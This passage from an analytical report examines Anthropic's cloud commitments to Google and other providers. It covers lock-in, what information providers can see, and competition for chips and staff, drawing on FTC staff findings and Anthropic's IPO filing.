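The minimum of $121.3 billion that Anthropic must spend on Google's cloud is also too large to be mainly a return of Google's own money. The shares that Google agreed to buy in March 2026, plus its option to buy more at the listing price, came to at most about $20 billion, or about a sixth of that minimum. Customers and other investors will have to supply most of the rest. A large part of the 2023 deal was circular spending, but today the commitment matters more as an ordinary long-term debt to a supplier.

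### Is Anthropic locked in?

One argument against lock-in is that Anthropic has many suppliers. It had two cloud partners in 2023 and has since added Microsoft, SpaceXAI and several smaller companies. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found a commitment of about $11.6 billion to Akamai alone. Anthropic has also built software that assigns work to Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD chips across different clouds. It says this software has lowered its costs and its dependence on any one supplier (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

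Yet the software took "years of significant investment to build". Anthropic has reduced its technical switching costs by making much of the investment in advance, which supports the staff's view that those costs were high. A younger developer with less money might have to choose one kind of chip and stay with it. Anthropic also cannot move a large job unless another provider has enough free chips to run it.

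Using several suppliers doesn't eliminate contractual costs either. Anthropic's three big cloud contracts each have a minimum, so if it moves enough work from Google to Amazon to fall below Google's minimum, it pays for the same computing twice. Anthropic has avoided depending on one company, but only by making large fixed commitments to several. Having several suppliers still improves its bargaining position, because it can offer any additional work to whichever has the best terms.

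Long commitments also bring lower prices, so there is reason to doubt that cloud providers simply forced them on Anthropic. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, one of the two main reasons for its operating loss that quarter. The FTC staff worried that developers might accept longer commitments than they otherwise would because the investment and the computing came as a package. The price difference suggests that Anthropic would have wanted some long contracts even without Google's investment, though perhaps smaller and shorter ones.

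Whether the minimums constrain Anthropic depends on its growth. Its computing and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion in the third quarter, or about $39 billion a year at that rate, while payments of $69.8 billion under all its commitments fall due in the 12 months after 30 September. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because payments and accounting costs can fall in different periods, but Anthropic has clearly contracted for much more computing than it was using. This may not be a problem, since the bill rose by 77% in the third quarter. If growth continues at close to that pace, Anthropic will soon use up its minimums and have more work to give to whichever provider is cheapest.

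A slowdown would be much harder for Anthropic. Many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). If they did, Anthropic could save money by ending its SpaceXAI contracts, which are worth up to $120.5 billion. Either side can cancel those contracts on 90 days' notice once their initial periods end in early 2027. Anthropic could not do the same with Google, so it would have reason to drop SpaceXAI and keep filling its Google commitment, even if SpaceXAI's computing were cheaper.

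## Access to sensitive information, and rivals' access to chips and staff

Google rents computing power to Anthropic, owns part of the company and sells its models to other businesses. Each role lets Google learn something about Anthropic, and Google also makes Gemini, which competes with Anthropic's Claude. FTC staff worried that a cloud provider might use what it learned from a partner to improve its own products. They also asked whether the partnerships could leave fewer chips and skilled staff for other AI developers.

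A provider can learn about a developer through rights in their contract, joint work between their engineers, or its own model marketplace. Only the contract rights and the joint work depend on the partnership. The host of a marketplace can see how well every model on it sells, including models from companies it has never invested in. Google, for example, would still know how much its cloud customers spend on Claude if it sold all its Anthropic shares.

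### Rights under the contract

Multiple partnerships gave the cloud provider access to some of the developer's core technology (models, training methods and source code). At least one of Anthropic's two deals must therefore include such access, but it may be the one with Amazon rather than the one with Google. In certain cases the provider could also test or commercialise the technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation." The FTC staff quoted nothing similar from Google.

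At least one contract explicitly required the companies to exchange financial and performance information. An unnamed provider received customer counts and other data about its partner's own API, and saw the partner's revenue trends every week. Such figures can be valuable to a competitor. If a partner's revenue jumps the week after it releases a coding tool, the provider learns that customers will pay for one, months before an outsider could be sure.

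Another unnamed provider had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. Training a model to imitate another model's answers can give it some of that model's abilities far more cheaply than developing them from scratch. The provider wrote that the data could "accelerate our development efforts" and help it judge what high-quality training data was worth.

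Data can also flow to the developer. In at least one partnership, again unnamed, the developer sought or planned to seek training data from the provider's products. The three providers hold vast amounts of text, images and video that outsiders can't collect from the web, so a developer might gain more from the exchange than it gave away.

### Engineers and chip design

Engineers who work side by side also pick up knowledge that isn't listed in any contract, such as which experiments failed. At least one partnership let employees join teams at the other company and spend most of their time there. One unnamed respondent called these embedded employees "the primary vehicle" for transferring information about technology and intellectual property. In a document, another unnamed company expressed interest in having senior engineers work with its partner on faster responses, fine-tuning and new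 model designs.

Developers met regularly with their providers to fix technical problems that were holding up their work. One unnamed company told the FTC in writing that its meetings with a partner could also include updates on performance and financial condition.

Designing a chip for a particular developer requires still more detail, including which calculations its models perform most often, how much memory they use and how large the next ones will be. Anthropic has publicly described working closely with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design unit, on future Trainium chips, and OpenAI helped Microsoft refine its Maia chip. FTC staff gave no such example for Google, but Anthropic uses so many TPUs that Google's engineers have ample opportunity to learn Claude's computing requirements.

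Providers had other reasons to work on chips with a partner. An unnamed participant estimated that co-design had given cloud providers more performance for the money, which can also make computing cheaper for the developer. At least one unnamed provider wanted to ensure that a major developer did not train its models solely on a competitor's chips, a motive that concerns chip sales and has little to do with copying models.

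### What a marketplace host can see

Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sell their own models alongside those of other developers. Hosting these models lets them see which ones customers choose, how much they use them and whether they prefer a fast, cheap model to a slower, more capable one. At least one provider, unnamed in the report, compared usage of its own and other companies' models and used the results in business decisions. This information covers many more developers than the partnerships do. Microsoft reported in 2024 that its catalogue held nearly 1,700 models.

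A cloud provider that hosts a developer's models sees only the sales on its own marketplace. It learns what the developer earns directly or through a rival cloud only if the developer shares that information or makes it public.

Anthropic's sales through marketplaces have grown greatly. Multiplying its revenue in each period by the marketplace share of revenue gives approximate sales. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) lists the revenue. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙) gives the marketplace share for 2023 to 2025, relaying a Reuters account of a confidential draft of the filing. EconoTimes reported the share for the first half of 2026.

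| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Share through cloud marketplaces | Approximate marketplace sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | $4.5 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | $124 million |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion | 47% | $2.2 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.286 billion | 48% | $7.8 billion |

The percentages slightly overstate what Anthropic keeps from these sales, because Anthropic counts the full price the customer pays as revenue and records the host's fee as a cost. Reuters calculated that the fee averaged about 16 cents per dollar in 2025. If the rate was the same in 2026, marketplaces supplied about 44% of Anthropic's revenue after fees.

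Google can also learn more from the published total than anyone outside the cloud business can. It knows its own sales of Claude, so it can subtract them from $7.8 billion to estimate Amazon and Microsoft's combined sales.

### From information to competitive harm

Access to sensitive information can harm competition only if a provider receives information that others lack, competes with the developer that supplied it, and uses it in a way that weakens competition. The documents show that at least some providers received sensitive information.

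Much of this information, such as weekly revenue and unpublished training methods, was also normally unavailable outside the partnership. Anthropic's October 2026 filing has since made its quarterly revenue public, so its partners have lost part of that advantage. Google would now gain more from details the published figures leave out, such as which customers are spending more and what Anthropic plans to release.

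The partners plainly compete with each other. An unnamed provider wrote that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" the provider, and Anthropic identified Google, Amazon and Microsoft in its October filing as competitors as well as cloud providers. But a partnership can make a provider compete less. Executives at one unnamed provider agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI after investing in a developer. A provider that stops developing its own models has little use for a partner's secrets. The harm to customers may then be the loss of an independent competitor, which is different from the harm the staff emphasised.

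Another unnamed provider expected its partnerships to "serve as a bridge until our own model is competitive". The staff took this to mean that it wanted to learn how to build advanced models, but the provider may simply have planned to sell its partner's model until its own was ready. The staff's reading has better support in a different document, where an unnamed provider expected to "more quickly learn the 'art' of refining and reinforcing these types of models".

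There is much less evidence that providers used the information against their partners. The staff found a plan to train on a partner's outputs, but did not report whether the provider carried it out or whether its models improved. One respondent, also unnamed, described a risk of cloud providers "cloning" their partners' research. This shows that people in the industry took the danger seriously before the FTC published anything about it, but the respondent was describing a risk, not an actual case of copying.

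Even proof that a provider had used a developer's information would not establish harm to competition. If a developer knowingly licensed its methods in return for money and chips, and the provider then built a better model, customers might benefit. The harm would come later, if developers invested less in research because they expected their suppliers to copy it, or if they had accepted the terms only because nobody else could provide enough computing. FTC staff did not try to measure either effect. Two commissioners dissented from this part of the report, calling it speculative, and their criticism is strongest on this point.

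### What Google can learn about Claude

Google sells both Gemini and Claude on Vertex AI, and it needs to track each customer's Claude usage to bill for it. It could use that information to offer Gemini discounts to customers whose Claude spending was rising. Even a few such customers might matter a great deal to Anthropic. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reported that two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and that the five largest supplied about a quarter in 2026.

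Google's financial interest in Claude reduces its incentive to favor Gemini, its own model. When a customer buys Claude on Vertex AI, Google earns a fee, sells the computing behind it and benefits a little as a shareholder. But Google keeps the whole price when the customer buys Gemini, so it will often still prefer to sell that.

According to 龙, Anthropic's draft filing warned that cloud providers can see its prices and commercial terms, and that this may affect how they allocate computing and how hard they promote its products. A provider could use this knowledge without copying anything. If Google knew that Anthropic had promised a large customer fast service, for example, it could charge Anthropic more for the extra chips needed to provide it. Companies list many unlikely risks in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning does not mean that Google has behaved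 this way.

An information barrier could limit the risk by preventing people who handle a partner's data from sharing it with colleagues who build competing products. At Google, it might stop the cloud staff who support Anthropic from passing what they learn to the Gemini team. The staff report describes no such barrier at any of the three providers and quotes no contract term that limits what Google may see. This is weak evidence that Google lacks a barrier, because confidentiality clauses are routine in large technology contracts and the staff had to withhold most of the terms they read. The FTC's technologists also listed the flow of information between a provider's divisions as a question for future work, so the study evidently had not answered it.

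British regulators found frequent contact between Google and Anthropic, which gives Google regular opportunities to learn how Anthropic works. It is not public whether Google receives Claude's training methods, weekly revenue figures or outputs for training Gemini.

### Who gets the chips

In 2023 an unnamed cloud provider wrote that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" that needed chips for short periods. The startups wanted to train or fine-tune models and bring products to market, but could not commit to long contracts. FTC staff said they did not know whether the provider's capacity had changed since.

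The document proves that chips were scarce, but not that a partnership caused the shortage, since the quoted passage does not mention a partner. An internal complaint that steep discounts encouraged hoarding by a few large customers is stronger evidence of a link, but the staff did not publish the customers' names. The staff also described waits of several months for AI chips "in late 2023", but the article they cited appeared in April of that year. By April, Microsoft was already supplying OpenAI, but Amazon had not yet invested in Anthropic and Google had not yet agreed to its $2 billion investment. The shortage therefore began before most of the money in Anthropic's two deals arrived.

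The staff's larger concern was that a cloud provider might refuse chips to its partner's rivals. It would lose their rental income but could gain if its partner won their customers. Google's stake in Anthropic adds little to this incentive, because Google already competes with those rivals through Gemini. If a rival lost a dollar of value, Google would gain 14 cents if the dollar went to Anthropic, in which it holds roughly 14%, and the whole dollar if it went to Gemini. Refusing would also achieve little if the rival could rent from another cloud, which is easier when chips are plentiful.

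Chips were still scarce in 2026. Anthropic paid significantly more for short-term computing than for similar capacity under long contracts, and a start-up that can't commit for several years faces the same higher prices with far less money. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, the interviewer cited reports that less new data-centre capacity would open over the next year than the industry had expected. The analyst replied that Anthropic had more room for error than a smaller lab because it had spread its computing across many providers. He also distinguished capacity under contract from capacity that has power and permits.

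*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing includes $417 billion in future computing and infrastructure leases. In the short run, the number of chips is fixed, so every chip reserved for Anthropic is one fewer for other developers to rent. Over several years the effect could reverse, because lenders are more willing to finance a new data centre when a large customer has already promised to use it. Small developers would benefit only if builders added more capacity than Anthropic and other large customers had reserved.

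### Who gets the staff

Few people know how to train the largest models. An unnamed respondent described the "talent bar" as "exceptionally high" and made access to these people a key objective for 2024. FTC staff left open whether the partnerships might concentrate these experts in a handful of companies.

A partnership could make it easier or harder for other companies to hire engineers. A provider that borrows its partner's engineers may need to hire fewer of its own, which leaves more for other employers. But if those engineers teach the provider how to build a competing model, it may then want a large research team to continue the work.

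The staff's clearest examples of movement between companies came from three other deals in 2024:

- In March, Microsoft made a deal with the start-up Inflection, and Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, became head of Microsoft AI.
- In June, Amazon made a deal with Adept, whose chief executive, David Luan, took over one of Amazon's AI units.
- In August, Google made a deal with Character.AI, reportedly worth $2.7 billion, and its chief executive, Noam Shazeer, returned to Google as a vice president.

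None of these start-ups was part of the partnerships that the FTC studied. The deals show that a large company can hire a start-up's leaders without buying the whole business, but not what happens to staff when a large company invests in a developer such as Anthropic. Shazeer became one of three people leading work on Gemini, so Google strengthened its rival to Claude by hiring from a company other than Anthropic.
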